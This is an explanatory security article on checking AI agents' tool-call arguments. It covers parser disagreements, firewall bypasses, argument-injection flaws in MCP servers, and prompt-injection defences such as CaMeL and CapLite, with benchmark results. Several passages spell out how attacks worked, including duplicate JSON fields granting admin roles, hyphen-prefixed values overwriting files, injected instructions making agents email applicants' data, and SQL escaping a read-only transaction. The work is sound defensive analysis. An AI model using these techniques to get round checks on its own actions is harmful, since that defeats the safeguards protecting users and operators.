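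Even with an allowlist, the checker must parse a command the same way the shell does, because it has to work out which program the command will start. If the checker rejects any syntax outside a small, well-understood part of the shell's language, the two parses can differ in far fewer ways.

### Two parsers in one database

Two parsers can disagree even about very simple text. This JSON object contains the same field twice:

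```
{"directory": "reports", "directory": "invoices"}
```

Ali and Smith point out in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* that the JSON standard recommends unique names but doesn't require them. The standard also doesn't specify which value to use when a name is repeated.

This gap caused a serious flaw in CouchDB, a database that stores JSON documents. CouchDB is written in Erlang but runs validation rules in JavaScript. In *Remote Code Execution in CouchDB* (2017), Max Justicz, who found the flaw, explains that the two parsers handled repeated fields differently. Given the object above, the JavaScript parser would keep only `invoices`. The Erlang parser would keep both values, but CouchDB's field lookup function would return the first, `reports`.

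CouchDB also stored user accounts as JSON documents, with a `roles` field that listed each user's privileges. Ordinary users weren't supposed to be able to give themselves any. An attacker could get around this as follows:

1. The attacker sent a new account document with two `roles` fields. The first contained the administrator role, and the second was empty.
2. The Erlang side parsed the document, kept both fields and passed them on as JSON to the validation function.
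3. The JavaScript parser kept only the empty field, so the function approved an account with no privileges.
4. CouchDB stored the document.
5. When the attacker used the account, the Erlang side looked up `roles`, found the administrator role and granted full control.

The flaw described in Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017) could, together with another flaw, give an attacker access to shell commands on the server. The advisory rates it critical and lists every earlier version as affected. Reviewing the account by hand wouldn't have helped much, because CouchDB's web interface also used JavaScript and showed the `roles` field as empty.

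The validation function barred ordinary users from assigning themselves any roles, rather than checking against a list of dangerous ones. It applied that rule correctly to the document it received, so a stricter rule in the same place would have made no difference.

CouchDB's developers changed the Erlang side to use the last copy of a repeated field, as JavaScript does. This fixed the known disagreement but left two parsers that might differ in other ways. Justicz advises against using more than one parser on the same data. If a project can't avoid it, he recommends making sure the parsers behave alike.

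Tool calls carry the same risk, because they pass as JSON through several programs, each of which may parse the arguments again. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) traces a call from the model provider through gateways and the agent's framework to the check, and then to the program that carries it out. The paper compares twelve parsers and five validators and reports that most pairs disagreed on some inputs. Of 4,693 schemas from deployed MCP servers, 558 produced different arguments or verdicts in different components. A disagreement is harmless if it doesn't affect the check's decision, as with a repeated comment field, so these numbers measure opportunities for error, not working attacks.

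### Firewalls and the servers behind them

Web developers have dealt with this problem for longer. A web application firewall reads each request to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. The website's software then parses the requests that get through. In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) searched for requests that the firewall and the website would parse differently.

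They began with attacks so simple that all the firewalls' standard rules blocked them. They then changed only the parts of the request around the attack text, such as the headers and the markers that separate parts of a form. Their software sent 373,670 requests through five firewalls to small test applications built with popular web frameworks. A request counted as a bypass only if the firewall let it through and the application then recovered the attack text.

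After removing requests with unnecessary changes, the researchers had 1,207 distinct bypasses:

| Format | Distinct bypasses |
|---|---|
| JSON | 557 |
| Multipart forms, often used for file uploads | 351 |
| XML | 299 |

Every framework was open to at least one bypass, as were the firewalls from Cloudflare, Microsoft and Google and the open-source ModSecurity. The researchers found no bypass for the fifth firewall, Amazon's. Because the software was looking for failures, the total measures how many separate disagreements a determined search can find, not how often real attackers succeed.

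Many of the firewalls also let through requests they couldn't parse. If the researchers had counted every request that passed a firewall as a bypass, more than half of the altered requests could have qualified, including many that no application could read. A website owner may let unparseable requests through to avoid turning away customers whose software sends slightly odd ones. An agent's developer has less reason to do so, because the model can rewrite a refused tool call.

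A check also has to cover every format the program behind it accepts. When the researchers converted ordinary form submissions to the multipart format, more than 90% of a small sample of real websites accepted them. So a firewall that parses ordinary forms correctly can still miss an attack in a format the site's developers never meant to use.

### When a proof of agreement is possible

Testing can find disagreements between the checker and the interpreter but can't show that none remain. For some languages, a program can prove whether there are any. The problem is usually stated as deciding whether two recognisers, programs that accept or refuse a string, accept exactly the same strings.

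Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, applied this problem to security as part of their work on LangSec. They argued that when programs exchange data as text, their security depends on parsers that do equivalent work. Whether anyone can verify this equivalence depends on the language:

| Kind of language | What it can describe | Can a program always decide equivalence? |
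|---|---|---|
| Regular | dates, record numbers, choices from a menu | yes |
| Deterministic context-free | nested structures that a parser can follow without guessing | yes, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time |
| Context-free in general | nested structures, including ambiguous ones | no |

A recogniser for a regular language needs only a fixed number of states. A program can compare two such recognisers by running both on the same characters and exploring every pair of states they can reach together. If one has 10 states and the other 12, there are at most 120 pairs. The recognisers accept the same strings if no reachable pair combines an accepting state with a refusing one.

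Suppose the checker accepts one or more digits, while the tool also accepts a minus sign in front of them. The tool accepts `-4` and the checker rejects it, so the search finds the difference within two characters. This difference is safe because the checker stops negative numbers before they reach the tool. The opposite case needs fixing, because the checker would then let through input that the tool isn't designed to handle.

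Nested structures are harder to compare because they require a stack that can grow without limit, so a program can't list every state. Deciding equivalence in the deterministic case was a famous open problem until Géraud Sénizergues solved it. He received the Gödel Prize for this in 2002 (Jančar, 2010, *A Short Decidability Proof for DPDA Language Equivalence via First-Order Grammars*). But *Simple grammar bisimilarity, with an application to session type equivalence* (2024) places the problem in the class TOWER, meaning that the known limit on the time required is a tower of exponents that gets taller as the problem grows. The same paper lists a fast method for a narrower class, simple grammars.

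A 1961 proof shows that no method can decide whether two context-free grammars are equivalent for every possible pair. Someone might still prove that two particular grammars are equivalent, but a developer can't count on a tool to do it. This is another reason to keep arguments simple. A program can easily compare two rules for a record number, but perhaps no program can compare two grammars for a rich query language.

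These results concern only which strings a parser accepts, not how it interprets them. Both of CouchDB's parsers accepted a repeated field, so a proof that they accepted the same strings would not have revealed the flaw. Ali and Smith argue that security depends on a stronger kind of equivalence, in which two grammars also produce matching parse trees. A program can decide whether any two context-free grammars are equivalent in this stronger sense.

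Even if the checker and the interpreter parse the text into the same tree, they may act on it differently. Ali and Smith describe a past flaw in GitLab, a service for storing code, where the back-end server applied a header that changes a request's type but the front-end server ignored it. As a result, some requests bypassed the front-end server's controls.

Working software may also have no clear grammar or parse tree to compare if programmers have scattered the parsing through its code. Ali and Smith found one program that parsed its input partly by using `grep` to search for a keyword. A proof about a grammar is most useful when the developer generates the parser from that grammar.

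### Rewriting the text or borrowing the parser

Canonicalising the text before the check can prevent many differences in how the checker and the interpreter read it, but only if the application passes on the rewritten text. If it passes on the original, the interpreter still receives the unusual text that canonicalisation removed from the checked copy.

Akhavani and colleagues built a tool of this kind for multipart forms. Its parser, which they generated from the published grammar, stores only the necessary parts of a request. The tool then writes a new request from those parts, which removes any unusual packaging. They tried it on 63 of their bypasses. It refused 55 and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. It also accepted the valid forms they took from three software projects' tests. It doesn't yet handle JSON or XML.

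Canonicalisation fails if two programs have different standard forms. In 2020, researchers found such a flaw in a product from the networking company F5 that ran one web server in front of another. According to Ali and Smith, both servers standardised web addresses, but only the back server removed certain text after a semicolon. An address could therefore satisfy the front server's rules and still lead the back server to a protected file.

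Another remedy is for the checker to use the interpreter's own parser or grammar, as Dejector does for SQL. This works less well for Bash, because Bash parses a line before expanding it. From Bash's parser, the checker would get the word `$YEAR/*.txt`, not the file names. The checker could try to perform the expansions too, but some of them insert the output of another command, which it would have to run before it could decide whether the whole line was safe.

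### Parsing a call once

The checker and the tool can't disagree about the original text if only one program ever parses it. In a parse-once design, the application turns the model's JSON into an object, checks that object and gives the same object to the tool. The original text goes no further. The file-search tool could do it like this:

```
def no_repeats(pairs):
    fields = dict(pairs)
    if len(fields) < len(pairs):
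        raise ValueError("A field appears twice")
    return fields

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Search:
    pattern: SearchPattern
    directory: str

def parse_call(text):
    fields = json.loads(text, object_pairs_hook=no_repeats)
    return Search(parse_pattern(fields["pattern"]),
                  FOLDERS[fields["directory"]])

search = parse_call(text)
if allowed(search):
    log(search)
    run_grep(search)
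```

Python's JSON parser normally keeps the last copy of a repeated field without warning, but here `no_repeats` raises an error. `parse_call` copies only the two fields the tool needs, so an extra field never reaches `grep`. It also applies the pattern grammar and replaces the menu choice with a folder the developer listed in `FOLDERS`. The check, the log and the search all use the same `Search` object, and `frozen=True` prevents accidental changes to it.

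Some tools take an argument that contains JSON as text. The application has to parse that inner text at the same point and pass on the parsed result. Otherwise the tool will parse the text later, and its result may differ from the one that was checked.

If the tool runs on another machine, the application has to write new JSON from the approved object. It adds the call's identifier and protects the message against tampering, for example with a message authentication code, a short value computed from the message and a secret key. The receiving program recomputes the code and refuses the message if anything has changed. Because the code also covers the identifier, nobody can attach the approval for one call to another.

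The receiving program still has to parse this message, but the application wrote it in a plain form with no repeated or unexpected fields. Some parsers lose digits from very large integers. A developer can avoid this by limiting the size of integers or sending long record numbers as strings.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found that a design of this kind let through none of 7,412 crafted inputs, whereas strict validation alone failed against an attacker who knew how it worked. Such a test can include only the disagreements between checker and interpreter that the testers thought of. The better reason to trust the design is that the tool never receives the text in which those disagreements arise.

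However, the developer needs to control both ends, because an MCP server from another company parses messages with its own code and may not check a seal. The list of permitted fields also has to come from a schema that somebody has reviewed and stored. If the application accepts whatever schema the server currently sends, a malicious server can add a field and have it approved. Even if the object stays the same, the state of the computer can change after the check. For example, another program might replace the `reports` folder with a link to a private one before the search runs.

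Parsing the call once also doesn't help when an argument contains a second language. The Doris server can parse a tool call's JSON once, so that it and its checker have the same characters in `query`, but the database must then parse those characters as SQL. Bash likewise takes a command as text and doesn't accept a syntax tree that a checker has already approved. A program can avoid the shell by passing the search pattern in an argument list, but a developer who lets the model write whole shell commands can't avoid a second parse.

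## Can a well-formed argument still do harm?

Suppose a hotel gives every booking a five-digit number. Its cancellation tool can reject anything other than five digits, and any two parsers will probably read `48213` the same way, but the tool can still cancel the wrong guest's room if the model supplies another guest's booking number.

A value can fit its grammar, mean the same thing to every parser, and do harm for any of three reasons:

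- The called program gives the value a special meaning, as `grep` does with a hyphen at the start.
- The value names something the caller has no right to touch.
- The caller has the right, but the value isn't the one the user wanted.

A developer needs to know the program's options, the caller's permissions and the user's request to catch these problems, and a rule requiring five digits includes none of that information.

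### When a program reads a value as an option

Anthropic's Git server for MCP had a flaw like the one in the `grep` example. Its `git_diff` tool shows the differences between versions of a project, and takes a `target`, such as the name of a branch. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* explains that the server passed `target` directly to Git. Git treats a value that begins with a hyphen as an option, and one of its options writes the differences to a file instead of the screen. An attacker who influenced the model could overwrite any file the server could write to. The differences were usually empty, so this usually erased the file's contents.

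The attack needed no shell syntax, and the value was a valid string, so neither an argument list nor a plain string schema would have stopped it. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the repaired server rejects any value that begins with a hyphen, then uses Git to check that the value refers to something in the repository, such as a branch or a commit. This second check is much stricter than a rule about characters.

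Other developers have made the same mistake. OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026), published in September, describes a third-party Git server that didn't check for a leading hyphen in three of its tools. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-53107* (2025) describes an earlier command injection flaw in the same server.

### Separators, fixed options and narrow handlers

The two hyphens that Trail of Bits recommends before a model's values work well for `grep`. In `git diff`, however, they separate versions from file names, so Git would look for a file with the branch's name. Recent versions of Git have a separate marker, `--end-of-options`, for this purpose. A developer can also put fixed text in front of the value so that it can't begin with a hyphen:

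```
["grep", "-r", "-F", "--", pattern, directory]
["git", "diff", "--unified=3", "refs/heads/" + branch, "--"]
```

Git keeps branches under `refs/heads/`, so the full name still works. The developer has also fixed every option, and the model supplies only the values. If users want more lines around each change, the developer can add a whole-number field instead of letting the model write options.

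The `-F` in the first command makes `grep` search for the exact text. Without it, `grep` treats a full stop in a pattern as "any character", so a search for `3.5` also finds `315`. The separator alone doesn't prevent this, so the developer has to read the manual of each program the tool calls.

Flowise, a platform for building AI applications, shows what can go wrong when the tool is more general. Applications often start a local MCP server by running a command from their configuration, and Flowise accepted such commands from its users. Its developers knew this was risky, so they permitted only certain programs and stripped special characters from the input. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published by OX Security in April 2026, reports that OX Security's researchers still ran a command of their choice, because one permitted program has an option that runs other commands.

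Flowise's allowlist of programs covered only the first word of the command. It included a program that can start any other program, so it permitted nearly everything. PolicyLayer's *Flowise and Upsonic MCP Hardening Bypass*, a security vendor's account, says that the repair had to filter options as well as program names. If that filter is a list of forbidden options, somebody will have to update it whenever a permitted program gains a new option.

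OX Security proposed that developers write out the permitted commands in advance and let users choose among them. This replaces a general command with a narrow handler, the kind of tool that Trail of Bits ranks above lists of safe commands.

OX Security also wanted Anthropic to change MCP's official software libraries, which start whatever command an application gives them. It suggested restricting them to a predefined list of commands or, failing that, adding a setting that developers would have to switch on before running arbitrary commands. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic replied that this was expected behaviour, not a valid vulnerability, because the user has to approve the change to the configuration file. It later updated its security policy to urge caution with these local servers and to state that developers are responsible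 for securing the code. OX Security objected that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to find the problem.

Anthropic is right that a library for starting programs can't know which programs an application needs. But its answer about approval suits software on a person's own computer better than a service that accepts configurations from strangers, and OX Security found that it could run commands on six platforms with real users. Flowise's developers took on the task that Anthropic assigns to developers, but their filter still failed. A setting with an alarming name wouldn't have fixed that filter, though it might have warned other developers who hadn't thought about the risk.

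### Values that name something off limits

Anthropic's Git server had a second flaw. A user could start it with a setting that named one repository, and might reasonably expect this to restrict the server to that repository. But each tool call also carried a `repo_path`, which the server never checked against the setting. A call could therefore use an ordinary path, with no options, to access any other repository the server could reach.

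The repair in GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) works out where both paths really lead, then checks that the requested one lies inside the permitted one. In Python, such a check might look like this:

```
root = Path(allowed_folder).resolve()
wanted = Path(requested_folder).resolve()
if not wanted.is_relative_to(root):
    raise PermissionError("Outside the permitted folder")
```

`resolve()` follows links and removes the `..` parts that lead to a parent folder. Comparing the raw text would be unreliable even for paths without links or `..` parts, since `/work/reports-private`, for example, begins with `/work/reports` but is a different folder.

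The server also had a `git_init` tool that created a repository in any folder. Cyata's researchers found that they could turn a private folder into a repository and then use the other tools to load its files into the model's context. An attacker could also run code by combining the server with a separate tool that writes files. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) explains that Anthropic removed `git_init` entirely, rather than adding a path check, because the server was only meant to work on existing repositories.

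After these repairs, the server still accepted files from outside the repository in one tool, `git_add`, which takes a list of files to include in the next saved version of the project. If the agent then pushed that version to a shared server, it could upload private files too. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) attributes the flaw to a Git library function that didn't enforce the repository's boundary. The repaired tool calls Git's own command instead, which rejects files outside the repository.

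The Apache Doris server had a similar gap because its query validator did not check `db_name`. Apache's notice, *CVE-2025-66335* (Chen, 2026), lists every version before 0.6.1 as affected. A list of permitted database names would have kept SQL out of that field.

But such a list wouldn't settle who may use which database. Suppose it contains `sales` and `payroll`, and an analyst with access only to `sales` asks for `payroll`. The name is valid, and the resulting query may be harmless SQL. In June, *CVE-2025-66336* (Kirs, 2026) announced the second Doris flaw, which was similar. The server pasted a database name into a query for metadata, such as table names, and ran it without passing along the caller's authorisation. A caller could therefore see metadata from databases they weren't supposed to use. Version 0.6.1 fixed this flaw too.

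### Authorisation at the resource

The database is usually the best place to decide whether the analyst may read `payroll`, because every query has to reach it, whichever tool sends it. This works only if the database can identify the user the agent is acting for. Many applications instead connect through one shared account with broad rights, so the database applies the same permissions to every query, and a user can get the agent to read data that the user couldn't open directly. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy.

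The hotel can apply the same idea to its cancellation tool. Suppose guests use the tool through an assistant on the hotel's website. The query might be:

```
UPDATE bookings SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE number = ? AND guest_id = ?
```

The model supplies the booking number, and the application takes `guest_id` from the guest's login. If the model writes another guest's booking number, no row matches both conditions and the database changes nothing. This works whether the model made a mistake, followed a hidden instruction or did what a dishonest guest asked. It would fail if `guest_id` were an argument in the tool call, because whoever influenced the booking number could then influence `guest_id` too.

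After its review of MCP servers, Akamai recommends that a server both validate every parameter and access the backend system through an account with only the rights it needs.

### A permitted value that nobody asked for

Now suppose the user is a receptionist who can cancel any guest's booking. She asks the agent to cancel booking 48231, but the model writes `48213`. That number has five digits, the booking exists and she has permission to cancel it, so the call would pass every check so far and another guest would lose a room. Letting the model take only numbers from untrusted text, as Jacob and colleagues did, wouldn't help either, because the wrong booking number is still a number.

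The application can detect the mistake only by comparing the value with what the receptionist asked for, or by keeping a record, called provenance, of where the value came from.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on Willison's idea of separating a privileged model from a quarantined one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. If the receptionist asks the agent to cancel the booking in Ms Ito's latest email, the process would go roughly as follows:

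1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short Python program:

```
email = latest_email(sender="Ito")
number = quarantined_model("Find the booking number", email)
cancel_booking(number)
```

2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and records that the text came from an outside sender.
3. The quarantined model extracts a booking number. The interpreter records that this number depends on the email.
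4. Before calling `cancel_booking`, the interpreter checks the number and its history against a security policy. The hotel's policy might require that the number belongs to one of Ms Ito's own bookings, or that the receptionist confirms any number taken from an email.

The program is complete before CaMeL opens the email, so hidden instructions in the email can't add a step, such as sending someone the guest list. They can still change the number, because the program takes it from the email. Only the policy in the last step protects against this, and someone has to write that policy for each tool.

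CaMeL's records can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent read job applications from a database, a second sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The coordinator correctly treated the applications as untrusted, but it put a summary of them into its written instructions to the messaging agent. Those instructions included one the researchers had hidden in the database. The messaging agent treated everything in them as its user's request, so it emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

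The researchers' remedy sends trusted instructions and untrusted data to the next agent separately. In their multi-agent tests with five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with the remedy. The agents completed fewer tasks with the remedy, although the loss was modest for the strongest models. The researchers switched off all security policies in these tests, so the results concern attacks that add or change steps and don't measure how well CaMeL catches a wrong booking number.

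### Matching values to the request

CapLite checks the values more directly. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, designed it for small models, which often fail to write the programs that CaMeL needs. It relies on fixed rules and ordinary code for its security decisions:

1. Before the agent starts, CapLite sorts the tools into those that only read and those that change something, using the verbs in their names and descriptions. It also marks the sensitive arguments, which determine whom or what an action affects. These include recipients, accounts, amounts and record numbers.
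2. A model that sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions plans the calls that will change something. It can leave placeholders for values it doesn't yet know. Nothing the agent reads later can add a call to this plan.
3. The agent looks up what it needs, using only tools that read.
4. A model fills each placeholder by choosing from values that the code has extracted from the results. It can't write a value of its own.
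5. Before each planned call, the code checks that every sensitive argument exactly matches something in the request.

If *G(q)* is the set of values and short phrases in a request *q*, the last check is:

```
allow the call only if every sensitive argument is in G(q)
```

For the request "Cancel booking 48231", the set contains `48231` but not `48213`, so CapLite would refuse to cancel the wrong booking. Part of a number doesn't count as a match, so if the user mentions 100 euros, the agent can't pay 1 euro. If the receptionist asks for "the booking in Ms Ito's latest email", no number matches and CapLite has to ask her to confirm the number.

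The match is exact, but it covers only the values, not what the user said about them. If the receptionist writes "Cancel 48231 but keep 48213", both numbers are in the set, and a model that confuses them can still cancel the wrong room. Fixing the plan in advance at least prevents an attacker from exploiting this through an email. When Xu and colleagues let the model add calls after reading, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, because some attackers' goals used values that the user had mentioned.

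The researchers tested CapLite on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks with instructions hidden in the data. They used 15 open-weight models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. For comparison, they ran the same tests with CaMeL and with Progent, which has the agent's own model write a policy that states which calls are allowed:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 |
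|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 |

Progent's results suggest that how well an allowlist works depends on who writes it. Its policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models and blocked between a quarter and three quarters of the changes the agents tried to make under attack.

CapLite's zero follows largely from its design, since these attackers mostly wanted to reach accounts and addresses that the user had never mentioned. A more revealing test planted a false record that matched the user's own description of the real one, as an attacker might do by making a booking under Ms Ito's name. This attack succeeded against the undefended agents in 49 of 104 trials, against CaMeL in two and against CapLite in none. When the researchers tried a looser rule, which accepted a record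 if its description matched the request, 23 of 103 attacks succeeded, because a matching description doesn't establish who created the record.

Both defences severely reduce agents' usefulness. Under attack, agents with CapLite completed 29.0% of their tasks, compared with 50.2% for agents with no defence. CaMeL did about as badly, partly because some models couldn't write programs that ran. Weak models don't fully explain the losses, because Qwen3.5-9B, the best performer without a defence, fell from 84.4% of attacked tasks to 36.5% with CaMeL and 33.2% with CapLite. None of these models is a large commercial one of the kind CaMeL was designed for, so the losses may be smaller with those.

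Exact matching accounts for only part of CapLite's loss. When Xu and colleagues removed the check on eight of the models, success without attacks rose by 5.6 percentage points, and 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. They attribute most of the gap to the small models' planning. In 43% of CapLite's failures without attacks, the plan left out a change the task needed or got it wrong. Requests for confirmation accounted for 8% to 12% of failures. The test counted every such request as a failure because nobody was there to answer, so a receptionist who can answer would see a smaller loss than the test measured.

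CapLite doesn't apply the match to free-text fields, such as the body of an email, because a useful message will usually contain words that the user didn't write. Dates and times are also exempt. An attacker may therefore influence an email's wording but not its recipient, and an appointment's new time but not which appointment the agent moves. The agent's final answer to the user is also unprotected. CapLite doesn't stop an AgentDojo attack whose only goal is to get a sentence into that answer. Xu and colleagues left that attack out of the 13,935 because it involves no action.

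### Whether these cases count against allowlists

Flowise's allowlist failed because its developers listed program names when the danger lay in the options, and the character filter they added didn't help. The Git server had a permitted repository but never checked calls against it, and the Doris server didn't check the database name at all. Most of Anthropic's repairs restricted the Git server to references that exist and paths inside one repository. These flaws are evidence against allowlists drawn at the wrong level, but they don't justify going back to filters that list dangerous values.

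They do refute a stronger claim, that a grammar is enough. A grammar is the same for every user and every request. Whether `48213` is acceptable depends on who is asking and what they asked for:

```
number is in the grammar            the same for everyone
number is in Allowed(user)          depends on who is asking
number is in Requested(request)     depends on what they want
```

The last two lines are still allowlists, since anything outside the set is refused, but the application can't write them in advance. It has to get the second from the system that manages the bookings and build the third from the user's words.

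The first two checks are worth having for almost any tool, because they rarely interfere with legitimate work once set up correctly. The third is harder to recommend everywhere, because people often describe what they want without naming it, and an agent that accepts only values they have typed is much less useful. A hotel could sensibly require a match or a confirmation before its agent cancels a booking, but let the agent look up bookings without either.

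## What can be checked when the output is free-form text?

A coding agent might have a tool with this schema:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"code": {"type": "string"}},
 "required": ["code"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

Constrained decoding can guarantee that every finished call has exactly one field, called `code`, containing a string. But that string can be any Python program, including one that deletes the user's files. Similarly, a string field called `message` can hold any email, true or false.

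How much a further check can establish depends on what happens to the string next. A Python runtime might execute it, a browser might parse it as part of a page, or a person might read it.

### Why no checker can predict every program

Suppose a developer wants to refuse any program that would delete the `reports` folder. Searching the text for a delete command is easy, but it is not enough to tell what the program will do when it runs. The program may contain that command and never reach it, or it may delete the folder by some other means.

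Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules out a perfect check of program behaviour in Turing-complete languages, which can express any computation and include Python, JavaScript and Bash. If some programs in such a language have a behavioural property and others lack it, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

A short script shows why. Let `calculate()` stand for any calculation that touches no files:

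```
calculate()
delete("reports")
```

The script deletes the folder only if the calculation finishes. Anyone with a perfect deletion checker could therefore find out whether any given calculation finishes by putting it on the script's first line and using the checker to see whether the script would delete the folder. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine whether every calculation finishes, so a perfect deletion checker can't exist. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) makes the same argument with a variable whose value changes only if a simulated machine stops.

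Møller and Schwartzbach prove that even if every program is guaranteed to finish, no checker can always decide whether a program might fail on some input. Their textbook also gives an example without loops, a program that reads three integers and tests whether their cubes add up to 42. Whether any three integers pass this test was an open problem from 1954 until 2019, when more than a million hours of computing produced an answer. If the program deleted a folder whenever the test succeeded, a checker would have had to solve that problem to determine whether the program could ever delete anything.

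In practice, a developer can stop every program after ten seconds. A checker could then find out what a program does with one particular input by running it for that long, but it would need a sandbox to do so safely.

### Refusing whatever can't be proved safe

Rice's theorem still allows useful checkers that sometimes answer "maybe". According to lecture notes from the University of Oregon, an analysis cannot be automatic, guaranteed to finish and exact all at once. A security check can give up exactness. Møller and Schwartzbach call an analyser sound if it never gives an incorrect answer, even if it sometimes answers "maybe". If the application runs only programs that a sound checker has proved safe, no program with the forbidden behaviour gets through. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of permission to whole programs.

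The drawback is that the application also refuses harmless programs. Suppose a checker has to prove that a script reads only files in `reports`:

```
read("reports/may.csv")

for name in names:
    read("reports/" + name)
```

The checker can easily approve the first line because the path is fixed. The loop depends on `names`, and a name that contains `..` could lead to another folder. Unless the checker can trace where every name came from, it cannot determine whether the script is safe, so the application refuses a script that may do nothing more than add up monthly sales. The agent could write out twelve file names instead, but only if it knows them in advance.

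A checker that always answers "maybe" is sound but useless, so designers try to prove as many harmless programs safe as they can. Møller and Schwartzbach observe that modern analysers for real programming languages often give up soundness to gain precision and speed. For example, they may ignore some effects of reflection, which lets a Java program choose which code to call while it runs. This trade is sensible in a tool that looks for bugs, but an attacker trying to get past a security check would look first at the features it ignores.

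### Languages without the dangerous parts

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by having the model write in a language that has no way to express the harmful action.

Starlark is a small language based on Python that Google developed for its software-building tool, Bazel. It has no `while` loops and by default doesn't let a function call itself, so every program eventually ends. It also has no built-in way to open a file or a network connection. A Starlark program can affect the outside world only through functions supplied by the application that runs it.

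The Common Expression Language (CEL), also from Google, is smaller still. A CEL program is a single expression, such as this test for old support tickets:

```
ticket.status == "open" && ticket.age_days > 30
```

The expression produces true or false and changes nothing.

If none of the supplied functions can delete a file, no Starlark program can delete one, provided the interpreter has no flaws. The developer can therefore review a short list of functions once instead of analysing every new program. This review doesn't require predicting everything a program might do with every possible input, which a checker still can't do.

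Programs that are certain to finish still need limits on time and memory, because they may take far too long. Four nested loops of a million steps each make 10²⁴ steps, which would take about 32 million years at a billion steps per second.

Restricting a model to Starlark or CEL makes it less useful. Code in these languages can't use Python's libraries for statistics and charts, and a coding agent that works on an existing Python project has to write Python.

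### How LangChain narrowed its calculator

LangChain, a popular open-source library for building applications on language models, once did arithmetic by running model-written Python. Its `LLMMathChain` turned a question into code and passed it to Python's `exec` function, which runs any program it receives. *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an advisory from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, reports that an attacker could use prompt injection to run arbitrary code this way, and rates the flaw critical.

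LangChain's developers later replaced Python with a much smaller language. The model writes one mathematical expression, such as `37593 * 67`, and a library called NumExpr evaluates it. The only names LangChain gives the expression are `pi` and `e`.

This was the right kind of repair, but NumExpr's *Release Notes* explain that the library calls Python's `eval` on its input, so an expression could reach parts of Python unrelated to arithmetic. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) records that an attacker could again run arbitrary code until LangChain released another patch.

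NumExpr's developers added a filter that refuses certain characters and most uses of a dot to reach inside an object. It also rejected numbers in scientific notation and private variables that other software relied on, so the next version loosened it. Alted (2023), in *ANN*, announced another version because the filter was still causing trouble for pandas, a widely used data library, and other projects. A parser that accepts only numbers, operators and a few named functions, and calculates the result itself, would not need this filter because it would never pass the text to Python.

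LangChain's developers now recommend a calculator tool that the model calls with a single string, `expression`. This is more orderly than the old chain, but a schema with one string field would have permitted the attacks on either version. The program that evaluates the expression therefore has to provide the protection.

Another LangChain component, PALChain, had to accept whole Python programs because it answered multi-step mathematical questions. Its developers parsed each program into a syntax tree and could refuse import statements and calls to four dangerous functions. In 2023, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found that Python programs could do the same things in other ways. LangChain's developers lengthened the list of what could be refused, but INCIBE's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) reported that attackers could get around the longer list too in versions before 0.1.8.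 Parsing accurately showed the developers what each program's text contained, but they were trying to rule out a kind of behaviour that Python code can produce in many ways.

### How a read-only server allowed writes

SQL is harder to check than a calculator expression but easier than Python. A developer can allow only SELECT statements, which normally just read data, and still let an agent run queries nobody anticipated. Anthropic's reference Postgres server for MCP was also meant to provide read-only access. According to Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), it accepted any SQL but first opened a read-only transaction, in which the database refuses every write.

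The library that sent the query to the database accepted several statements in one string, so a query could close the read-only transaction with its first statement and change data with its second. The database enforced the read-only limit while the transaction lasted, but the server allowed the model's text to end the transaction.

The repair sends the text as a prepared statement, which Postgres limits to a single statement, so the text can't close the transaction and then write something. The repaired server also closes the database connection after every call. Datadog recommends a database account with restricted rights as well, but that alone wouldn't have stopped one caller from affecting the next. Before the repair, calls shared connections, so a caller could change a setting and, for example, make the database abandon any of the next user's queries that took longer than a millisecond.

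This repair combines a simple constraint with confinement. The server only has to ensure that the text is one statement, and the database handles the harder task of blocking writes. The repair protects only users who install it. Anthropic fixed its code in May 2025 and then retired the server, but in August people were still downloading the unfixed package about 21,000 times a week.

AWS's Postgres server tried to recognise dangerous SQL before the database received it, but the check had flaws. Rapid7, a security company, describes one in which an incomplete list of disallowed inputs let an attacker change data despite the read-only setting. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes another that could let an attacker run operating-system commands on the computer hosting the database. Version 1.1.7 of the server fixed both. AWS recommends using an account with only the privileges the server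 needs, so that "the database itself enforces the boundary regardless of what SQL reaches it".

A query that starts with SELECT isn't necessarily harmless, because it can call database functions, and some of those do more than read tables. A developer who wants to limit an agent to SELECT statements should therefore also restrict the database account's permissions.

### Text that another program parses later

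Many agents write text that nobody intends to run as a program, such as a summary shown on a web page, but a browser will still interpret any HTML in the summary.

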